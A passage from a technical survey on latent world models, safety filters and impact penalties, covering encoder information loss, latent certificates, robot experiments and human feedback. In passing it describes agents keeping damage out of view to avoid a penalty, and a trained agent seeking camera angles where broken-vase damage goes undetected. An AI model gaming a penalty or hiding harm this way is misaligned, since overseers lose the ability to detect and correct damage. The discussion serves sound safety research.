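Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AVL-JEPA* that, without an action loss, predicting future codes identifies observations only up to predictive equivalence. If two observations lead to the same distribution of future codes under every action considered, the prediction loss doesn't require the encoder to separate them. A spreading term doesn't help, because it doesn't depend on the actions that produced the codes.

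They also measured how well latent changes mirror physical ones. For pairs of candidate actions in a two-room navigation task, they compared how much the predicted latent changes differed with how much the physical changes differed. The rank correlation was 0.35 for *LeWorldModel* and 0.53 for their own method, which adds an action loss and training on noisy images. Even at 0.53, a penalty based only on latent distance would still often rank two actions wrongly.

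Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove a sharper result for linear systems. A mode is a direction in state space along which each step multiplies a deviation by a fixed factor $\lambda$. The deviation dies away if $|\lambda|$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, like the lean of a pole that nobody is balancing. They first show that a controller using only latent states can stabilize the system if and only if every mode with $|\lambda| \ge 1$ remains observable through the encoder.

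They then construct systems in which training discards all of the unstable modes. The state splits into an unstable part and a stable part, and the unstable part doesn't influence the stable one. An encoder that keeps only the stable part can therefore predict its next code perfectly. If the stable coordinates are normally distributed, rescaling them also satisfies the spreading term perfectly. Both losses are then at their minimum, but the controller gets no information about the unstable part. The reward-trained encoder in the vase corridor succeeds at its training objective in the same way, but the encoder here is trained without reward.

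They address this by reconstructing a whole sequence of $H$ actions from the first and last codes. If a linear decoder does this exactly on data with sufficiently varied actions, the encoder can't have discarded any direction that the actions can reach within $H$ steps. When each action consists of $m$ numbers, exact reconstruction needs a code with at least $mH$ numbers, so their experiments use the reconstruction loss as a soft incentive.

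| Task and controller | Prediction with spreading term | Prediction with action reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, linear feedback controller | 0% success | 100% success |
| Cart-pole, planner that samples action sequences | 100% success | 100% success |
| Two-legged walker, average speed | 0.08 to 0.46 m/s | 2.91 m/s |

In the second row, a planner that kept trying out action sequences in the learned model balanced the pole with either encoder, so the first encoder had not lost the unstable mode completely. It had lost too much local accuracy for the linear controller, which Toso and colleagues designed from the latent model near the balance point. Each success rate comes from ten trials.

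A moved box resembles a mode with $\lambda = 1$, since the displacement neither grows nor shrinks, and the theorem on action reconstruction covers it. The theory has no counterpart for irreversible damage such as a broken vase, because an agent in a linear system with no limit on its actions can always undo what it has done.

### When a certificate on latent states transfers

The guarantees so far specify which information survives encoding. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues ask what a safety calculation on latent states implies about the true state when some information has been lost. They assume a known function $h(s)$ that is nonnegative when the true state $s$ is safe. A function $g$ of the latent state is a certificate if it never overstates safety, meaning $g(\phi(s)) \le h(s)$ for every state the system can reach.

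Their impossibility proof uses the earlier system in which an unstable hidden variable $w$ leaves no trace in the visible variable $v$. They define safety as

$$h = (1 - v) - \ell w$$

where $\ell$ is a positive constant. If $v$ stays at 0 while $w$ grows, $h$ falls without limit. But $g$ keeps one fixed value, and no fixed value stays below an $h$ that falls forever, so no certificate exists.

The proof works only if the hidden variable is invisible and unstable, and safety keeps falling as it grows. If we replace $w$ by $\tanh(w)$ in the formula for $h$, the damage levels off at $\ell$, and $(1 - v) - \ell$ is a valid certificate. This certificate is pessimistic because it always uses the worst case for $w$.

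For less hopeless cases they prove a bound with two margins. Pick a reference state $s_z$ in each fiber. The fiber defect is the largest drop in true safety below that reference among the reachable states that share the code:

$$\Delta(z) = \sup_{s \in \phi^{-1}(z)} \big(h(s_z) - h(s)\big)$$

Suppose $g$ doesn't overstate safety at the reference states, and the controller keeps $g$ from falling faster than a rate set by a constant $\alpha$, according to the latent model. Let $e$ be the largest error in the model's predicted rate of change and $L$ the steepest slope of $g$. If the system starts with $g$ at or above $-Le/\alpha$, then at every later time

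$$h(s) \;\ge\; g(z) - \Delta(z) \;\ge\; -\Big(\frac{Le}{\alpha} + \Delta_{\max}\Big)$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the worst defect over all reachable fibers. The first margin pays for errors in the latent model, and the second pays for what the encoder left out. The lower limit is negative, so this isn't yet a guarantee of safety. The designer has to demand a correspondingly higher value of $g$ and check that the controller can maintain it.

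Whether the second margin is finite depends on how the hidden part behaves over time. In linear systems, the criterion is a form of detectability which requires that safety not depend on any hidden mode that doesn't die away. If the criterion fails, no suitably calibrated certificate transfers with a finite margin. If it holds, all of them do, given some boundedness conditions and leaving out borderline modes that neither grow nor decay.

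Mootz and colleagues illustrate this with $v$ held at 0.5 and $\ell = 0.5$. The latent safety estimate is then always 0.5, whatever the decay rate of $w$, but true safety depends on that rate. At a rate of 0.8, $w$ never exceeds 0.8 and true safety never falls below 0.1. At 0.5, $w$ tends to 1 and true safety tends to 0. At 0.25, true safety would tend to −0.5 (an original calculation from their formula).

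They then trained 60 small encoders to compress the four true state variables of a cart balancing a pole into two numbers. Safety was 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at either end, 2 metres away. For half of the encoders, they added a loss to make the cart's position recoverable from the two numbers.

| Measurement | Without position loss | With position loss |
|---|---|---|
| Error in recovering the cart's position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
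| Average latent model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders for which the bound left a usable safe region | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

A defect of 0.803 corresponds to about 1.6 metres of cart position, most of the way from the centre to the end of the track. This could not be detected from the latent model error, which was, if anything, slightly higher for the encoders that kept the position. The extra loss did not measurably reduce task performance, since both groups imitated the expert controller equally well.

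The last row counts how often the estimated bound was tight enough to be useful, with $\alpha$ set to 4. It doesn't count safe behavior; all 59 of those encoders kept the cart on the track, and the sixtieth, which didn't, is left out of the comparison. At $\alpha = 1$, only 3 of the 30 position-trained encoders passed, though none of the others passed at any setting. The estimates also came from samples of the true state, which an agent that learns from images doesn't have.

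### What carries over to impact penalties

The fiber defect carries over almost directly if an auxiliary value $V_x$ replaces $h$. The best single estimate for a fiber is halfway between its highest and lowest values of $V_x$, so the smallest achievable $\varepsilon$ is half that spread. The cart-pole result also suggests that a designer shouldn't take accurate latent predictions as evidence that a penalty is reliable.

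The impossibility result carries over less well, because bounded rewards and a discount below 1 keep values bounded, so the spread within a fiber is always finite. But a finite spread can still cover the entire range of values. With an auxiliary reward of 1 for each step the vase is intact and a discount of 0.9, the value is 10 in one of the merged states and 0 in the other. The broken state also doesn't have to be unstable to matter, since the harm comes from the vase staying broken.

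Assuming the worst is also less useful for a penalty than for a safety filter. A filter that can't distinguish two states can treat both as the worse one and block the action. A penalty has to be higher for some actions than for others. If it treats every crossing as one that breaks the vase, careless and careful crossings receive the same penalty, and the designer can only choose between an agent that breaks the vase and one that never crosses.

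The largest difference is that designers of impact penalties have no function $h$ to preserve, because they use these penalties for harms that nobody has listed. Mootz and colleagues could add a loss for the cart's position because they had already defined safety in terms of it. A broad set of auxiliary rewards, defined on full observations and not on the task's code, is a partial substitute. If an encoder preserves all their values, the penalty built from them satisfies the $2\varepsilon$ bound, but this bound only limits the difference between the latent penalty and the same penalty on true states. If none of the auxiliary rewards depends on the vase, both penalties are zero when it breaks, so the bound holds even though the penalty misses the damage.

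## Detecting and restoring missing safety information

To use any of these bounds, a designer has to find out what information a trained encoder has kept. Roboticists have checked this for latent safety filters, in simulation and on real robot arms. The designer of a safety filter specifies the failure in advance, so the researchers could measure how much information about it reached the latent state and try to restore what was missing.

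### How a latent safety filter works

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) builds its filter on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory. This method determines whether a robot can stay out of one set of failure states, whereas relative reachability covers many target states.

The filter needs a world model and a classifier $\ell(z)$, trained on labelled images to be positive for safe latent states and negative for failures. From these it computes a safety value:

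$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

Here $z'$ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action $a$. $V(z)$ is roughly the lowest safety score the robot will encounter, now or later, if it acts as safely as it can. If $V(z)$ is negative, the model predicts that the robot can no longer avoid a failure. The computer learns $V$ by trial and error inside the world model's predictions, so the real robot doesn't have to fail again during this stage.

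When a person or a policy proposes an action, the filter predicts the next latent state. If $V$ at that state is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest safety value.

In one simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. $V$ turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. The filter reduced the share of runs in which a block fell from 36 to 20 percent. On a real arm, a policy trained on poor demonstrations spilled sweets from an open bag in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced this to 4, and in 3 of those the robot spilled a single sweet.

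In the vase corridor, let $\ell$ be 1 while the vase is intact and −1 once it is broken. If $V$ is computed on the true states, it is 1 after a careful crossing and −1 after a careless one, so the filter blocks only the careless crossing. If it is computed on the four latent states, the classifier has to give square 3 the same score whether or not the vase is broken, so the filter treats both crossings alike.

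Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the training data must include some failures. Of their 1,300 recordings with the bag of sweets, 150 showed spills, and people labelled the failures by hand.

### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, by Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, tests what happens when the latent state lacks the information that $\ell$ needs. In the first experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. One filter used a world model trained on colour images alone, and the other also had infrared images, which show temperature directly. In 20 trials each, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 85 percent of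 its trials.

On average, the colour-only filter intervened before the wax reached the limit, but its learned response usually left the pan where it was. Its world model had not captured how lifting the pan affects the danger. Given the start of a recording, the model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating.

In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle starts on a hot patch of ground and has to leave before it overheats. The colour image shows burn damage only after the vehicle has left the patch. The filter with infrared drove the vehicle off quickly, whereas the colour-only filter kept it on the patch, where the damage never became visible. The corridor with shards created the same incentive to keep damage out of view, because the agent could avoid a penalty by not going back to the square that revealed it.

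In the second real-world experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. A camera shows a spill as soon as it happens, but it doesn't show whether the bottle contains rice, which a touch sensor on the gripper can provide evidence of. In 50 trials with a filled bottle, the colour-only model put the probability of a spill below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. The model with touch made this mistake once.

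Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy call the wax problem an estimation gap, because the observations don't show whether the robot is failing now. They call the rice problem a prediction gap, because the observations show a failure once it occurs but not that it is coming. Either gap could affect an impact penalty, because computing one requires detecting damage that is already present and, with an inaction rollout, also predicting damage that will appear later.

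### Measuring what the latent state reveals

To detect an estimation gap, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy estimate the mutual information between an observation $X$ and its safety label $Y$:

$$I(Y; X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Their difference divided by $H(Y)$ is the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes, from 0 to 1. The prediction loss of a simple linear classifier trained on the encoder's output serves as an estimate of the remaining uncertainty. The true share may be higher, because the classifier may not use all the information in that output.

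| Input to the encoder | Wax: share of uncertainty removed | Wax: classifier accuracy | Rice: share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.962 |
| Infrared (wax) or touch (rice) | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.221 |
| Both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.968 |

Accuracy is a poor guide when failures are rare, so the 0.870 accuracy for colour images in the wax task may be less impressive than it sounds. If one state in ten is unsafe, a classifier that always answers "safe" is right 90 percent of the time without reducing uncertainty about which states are unsafe.

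The last column shows why the rice task needs a different test. Colour images score 0.962 because they almost fully determine whether rice has already spilled, even though they can't show that a spill is coming. The second test gives the world model three steps of a recording, has it predict the next 16 without new observations, and compares the predicted outcome with the real one. The models with and without touch did almost equally well on average across all the rice recordings. But where their predictions disagreed, the model with touch was right about three quarters of the time.

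A designer could apply both tests to an impact penalty by replacing the safety label with the condition of an object, such as intact or broken. But a high score may reflect only a correlation in the data. Suppose the corridor's data come from an agent that always crosses carelessly. The vase is then intact whenever the agent is in square 1 or 2 and broken whenever it is in square 3 or 4. A classifier can predict the vase's condition perfectly from the square alone, so the encoder that drops the vase gets the highest possible score of 1. This correlation disappears as soon as the agent crosses carefully.

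### Repairs when the sensors fall short

The obvious remedy for the wax task is to give the robot an infrared camera. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy also tried a cheaper one that uses infrared only during training. Their modified world model receives colour images but is trained to reconstruct both colour and infrared images. With the resulting filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

The extra training improved the model's prediction of how actions affect later safety, but it didn't add temperature information to the colour images, and the encoder's information score stayed low at 0.15. The filter had learned to lift the pan, but its timing was still imprecise. It intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter that received infrared images during use.

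For the bottle, they left the world model unchanged and made the filter more cautious through conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from past failures. They collected the model's predicted spill probabilities for 50 action sequences that had caused spills, and aimed to let through at most about 12 percent of such sequences. Their formula sets the threshold at the sixth-lowest of the 50 predictions. If a new spill resembles the old ones, its prediction is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold and passes the filter is at most 6/51, or about 12 percent.

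The threshold was 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. With a filled bottle, both filters let the robot spill rice in 14 percent of 50 trials, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed the motion in 60 percent of trials and the colour-only filter in 18 percent. Calibration restored safety to the colour-only filter but did not restore the missing information, so that filter refused most harmless pours.

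### Information that the encoder drops

A colour image doesn't record temperature, so a better encoder could only have inferred it from indirect signs such as melting. By contrast, in the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, the camera showed the movable block clearly, but the world model's encoder discarded the information about it.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* states the distinction formally. If two true states produce the same observation, every encoder that uses only that observation gives them the same latent state. A second encoder that receives the same observations can therefore separate states that the first encoder merged, but not states that produce the same observation. To check where the information was lost, the designer can train a new network to recognize the harm directly from the observations. If it succeeds, the information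 was available and the original encoder dropped it. If it fails, the sensors may not have captured the information, or the training may have been inadequate.

To compare encoders, Mootz and colleagues use recorded transitions, each consisting of a latent state, an action and a label. A transition is a hazard if the ball hits the block or a wall during the action or while braking afterwards. Neural encoders almost never produce exactly the same code twice, so the researchers group similar codes and actions into cells. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards, the overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard:

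$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

For example, suppose one cell has 50 safe transitions and no hazards, a second has 30 safe transitions and 1 hazard, and a third has 20 safe transitions and 5 hazards. The two cells with hazards contain 50 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 0.5.

The overlap measures the minimum loss of safe transitions for a filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded hazards. Such a filter must refuse every cell that contains a recorded hazard, along with all the safe transitions in that cell. Refusing only those cells achieves the minimum. Unlike the fiber defect, the overlap can be computed from labelled outcomes alone, without access to the true state.

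### Three places to put the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three ways of building a filter from the same labelled data. The simplest is to train a classifier on the planner's existing latent state. The second is to add label prediction to the world model's training, so the planner and the filter use the same representation. The third is to leave the world model unchanged and train a separate encoder on the safety labels. They calibrated all three filters to accept at most 2 percent of hazards, and all three came close to that overall.

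| | Classifier on the planner's latent state | Labels added to world-model training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The separate encoder did best on every row. Its code had only 20 numbers, compared with 192 for the other two, so code size doesn't explain why the others did worse. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 percent of its goals, but 37 percent of its episodes ended against a wall and 11 percent against the block. With the separate encoder, these collision rates fell to 6 and 1 percent. The other filters had even fewer wall collisions, largely because they stopped the ball before it got far.

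The third row shows that an overall guarantee can hold even when the filter misses one kind of harm much more often than others. The filter on the planner's latent state accepted about 2 percent of all hazards but 15.3 percent of those that the block caused. The remaining hazards were collisions with fixed walls, which can be predicted from the ball's position and speed alone. An impact penalty could likewise look reliable on average if most of the damage in the test data involved things that the encoder already had to represent for the task.

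Adding labels to the world model's training had surprisingly little effect. Mootz and colleagues report results for only one weight on the added loss, and a larger weight might have preserved the block better. They also trained the first two designs only once each, in one maze. Overlap also depends on the number of cells. With 200 cells instead of 100, the separate encoder's overlap was 0.37, and the planner's was 0.84 to 0.86. The refusal rates partly reflect how well each classifier learned, since the same kind of classifier trained on the true state refused 25.9 percent of safe actions, more than the one on the separate encoder.

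Even so, the comparison supports giving an impact penalty its own encoder instead of adding to the policy's encoder. The designer would need to train the separate encoder on something other than safety labels, such as the values of a broad set of auxiliary rewards.

Labels can also help when the encoder is left unchanged. Suppose every episode in the corridor starts with an intact vase and somebody labels each crossing that breaks it. A classifier that receives the square and the action can learn that crossing carelessly from square 2 is harmful, even though careful and careless crossings lead to the same latent state. If some episodes start with the vase already broken, the classifier will also reject careless crossings that do no further damage. These safe transitions share a cell with hazards, so they count towards the overlap.

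### Why model uncertainty doesn't reveal the omission

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a safety filter that becomes more cautious when the world model seems unreliable. The method trains several networks to predict the next latent state. If the networks disagree by more than a calibrated threshold, the filter treats the prediction as a failure and steers away from it. In the paper's example, the training data never showed a car entering one of two forbidden areas. When the world model predicted what would happen there, its images showed the car jumping to a safe place.

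In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that enters a slippery area and travels 1.5 times as fast as it did in training. The networks' predictions were wrong, but their disagreement stayed low. Instead of disagreement, Cao and Bansal measure the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder produces from the next image. Their filter then uses the lowest safety value within a radius that depends on recent errors.

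Neither disagreement nor prediction error would reveal a vase that the encoder omits. The corridor's four latent states are perfectly predictable, so both signals would be zero even while the agent breaks the vase.

### Feedback from people

People can notice damage that an agent's model leaves out. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that has to push a box across a room quickly. Its model contains everything it needs for the task but omits the fact that pushing the box over a rug dirties the rug. The robot collects feedback about its actions, trains a model that predicts a penalty for each state and action, and plans again with those penalties.

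Experiments in two small simulated worlds compared several kinds of feedback. A person could state the exact penalty for a randomly chosen action, approve or reject the action, correct the robot while it worked, or demonstrate the task. Corrections reduced side effects with the fewest samples, but they require someone to watch the robot constantly. Demonstrations were less reliable because they provide no information about states the person never visits.

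Their planner puts the task first, then reduces side effects as far as it can without losing more than a fixed amount of task reward, called the slack. It doesn't use a factor like $\beta$ to weigh side effects against the task. To find the smallest slack that avoids all known side effects, a program solves the task once with every action available and once without the harmful ones. In the corridor, the best return from square 1 is 0.980 with careless crossings and 0.881 without them, so a slack of 0.099, the difference, is enough to protect the vase.

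But feedback doesn't restore a missing feature. Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the floor surface from the information used to predict penalties, leaving only whether the robot was pushing the box, and the robot became worse at avoiding side effects. Suppose the rug covers a fifth of the floor, and the penalty for each push is 10 on the rug and 0 elsewhere. A model without surface information learns a penalty of about 2 for every push. The shortest route then has the lowest predicted penalty, even if it crosses the rug.

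If people repeatedly reject an action in some situations and approve it in others that have the same code, the code probably omits something they care about. Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed in 2018 that agents use human feedback to find such "blind spots". Occasional contradictions could also come from people's mistakes, so a designer would need several judgments of each situation. Even after finding a blind spot, someone has to work out what information is missing and change the sensors or the encoder.

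### Questions and clues about what people want

An agent can also ask before it acts. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent first locks every feature that it isn't sure it may change. It asks a person which of these features it may change only if it can't finish the task with all of them locked. In the corridor, an agent that represents the vase would lock the vase's condition and cross carefully, but one that represents only the square would have no vase feature to lock or ask about. Klassen and colleagues point out that this method works only if the state includes the relevant features.

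People also have to understand the question. Klassen and colleagues warn that someone may not know what the terms in a learned model refer to, such as how small an object has to be to count as "small". Asking about the planner's code in the maze experiment is even harder, because the code consists of 192 unnamed numbers.

According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, Shah and colleagues (2019) infer people's preferences without asking them questions. They use the state in which the agent finds the world, assuming that people have already arranged it to suit themselves. For example, an intact vase in a busy corridor suggests that people have been walking around it. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner and colleagues, 2021) extends this idea to learned features. But if the learned features are the same for an intact vase and a broken one, the agent has no evidence that people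 took care to avoid the vase.

One remedy doesn't depend on the agent's representation. Saisubramanian and colleagues propose that a person rearrange the surroundings, for example by taking up the rug. The person studies sample routes the agent plans to follow, estimates the damage, and chooses a change that prevents enough of it to be worth the effort. The agent then plans its task in the new layout without learning about rugs. In the corridor, the owner could move the vase. This works even with completely merged states, provided the owner foresees the damage and can change the layout.

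### What the repairs cost

Most of these repairs require someone to identify the harm, a step that impact penalties were meant to make unnecessary. The wax experiment needed a temperature limit, an infrared camera during training and 180 recordings. Mootz and colleagues used a simulator to label the actions in 3,000 episodes, and Saisubramanian and colleagues allowed up to 7,000 questions to a simulated person. This much work is reasonable for one well-understood danger, but it becomes impractical if a household robot needs a similar effort for every object it might damage.

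Designers need less foresight when they use feedback, because a person can object to damage that nobody predicted. But the objection comes after the damage unless the person can judge an action before the robot takes it. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore restrict their method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. Impact penalties are meant to prevent side effects from happening even once, including those too serious to learn about by experience.

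Extra sensors could suit that aim better. A designer who trains a world model to reconstruct touch, sound and depth as well as colour doesn't have to list the harms that each might reveal. Touch could help distinguish a full bottle from an empty one, or a firm shelf from a loose one. The experiments don't establish how well extra sensors reveal harms that the designer didn't anticipate, because Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy chose each sensor to match a danger they already knew about.

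A designer can also keep some known harms out of training and use them for testing. If the penalty's encoder was trained on broad auxiliary rewards and no examples of broken vases, its response to a broken vase is some evidence of how it would respond to harms nobody has listed. Training the encoder on broken vases makes this test much less informative about unlisted harms.

### A test with paired states

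Such a test is cleanest when it compares states that differ only in the harm. This avoids the correlation that made the information score misleading in the corridor. The agent is in square 3 in both states, so its position can't indicate the vase's condition.

For their maze experiment, Mootz and colleagues drew 600 scene pairs at random from 1,794 candidates and rendered the earlier camera frames so that the motion readings were identical within each pair.

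The designer should test the penalty itself as well as the distance between codes, because the distance can increase greatly while the filter still fails on most pairs. Adding labels to the world model's training increased the median distance within a pair about 900-fold, to 0.011 times the distance between hazardous scenes from different pairs, but the filter was right for both scenes in only 10 percent of pairs. With the separate encoder, this ratio was 0.88 and the filter was right for both scenes in 86 percent of pairs.

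The following version for impact penalties is an original proposal. The experimenter chooses a harm and uses a simulator to create two outcomes from the same starting state, one with the harm and one without. Both are compared with the same baseline. The experimenter then follows the two outcomes through each stage of the penalty calculation and notes where the difference between them disappears.

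| First stage at which the two outcomes look the same | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | The sensors don't register the harm | Add a sensor or use a longer history |
| Latent state | The encoder drops the difference | Give the penalty its own encoder |
| Estimated auxiliary values | The value network ignores it, or no auxiliary reward depends on it | Compare with values computed on the true state |
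| Final penalty | Different errors or effects cancel out | Inspect the individual value differences |

A small remaining difference may be too small to deter the agent, so the experimenter should multiply it by $\beta$ and compare the result with the reward the agent could gain by causing the harm.

The test also needs pairs that differ in something harmless, such as a shadow or the position of a cushion. An encoder that exaggerates every visual detail would pass the first part of the test, but a penalty built on it would discourage ordinary movement. For delayed harms, the experimenter should add pairs in which the damage hasn't happened yet, such as a vase on a moving belt and one on a stationary belt, and check what an inaction rollout predicts for each.

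The number of pairs limits how rare a miss the test can detect. If 600 independent pairs produce no misses, the experimenter can be 95 percent confident that the penalty misses fewer than about 0.5 percent of pairs drawn in the same way. This bound doesn't apply to states that a trained agent seeks out. An agent that gains reward from undetected damage may find the few angles or lighting conditions in which the vase's code doesn't change. The experimenter should therefore add states that trained agents reach, and repeat the test whenever the encoder changes.

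The pairs can only contain harms that someone thought to include and the simulator can represent. If the simulator doesn't model gas, no pair will show that the encoder doesn't represent a gas leak.
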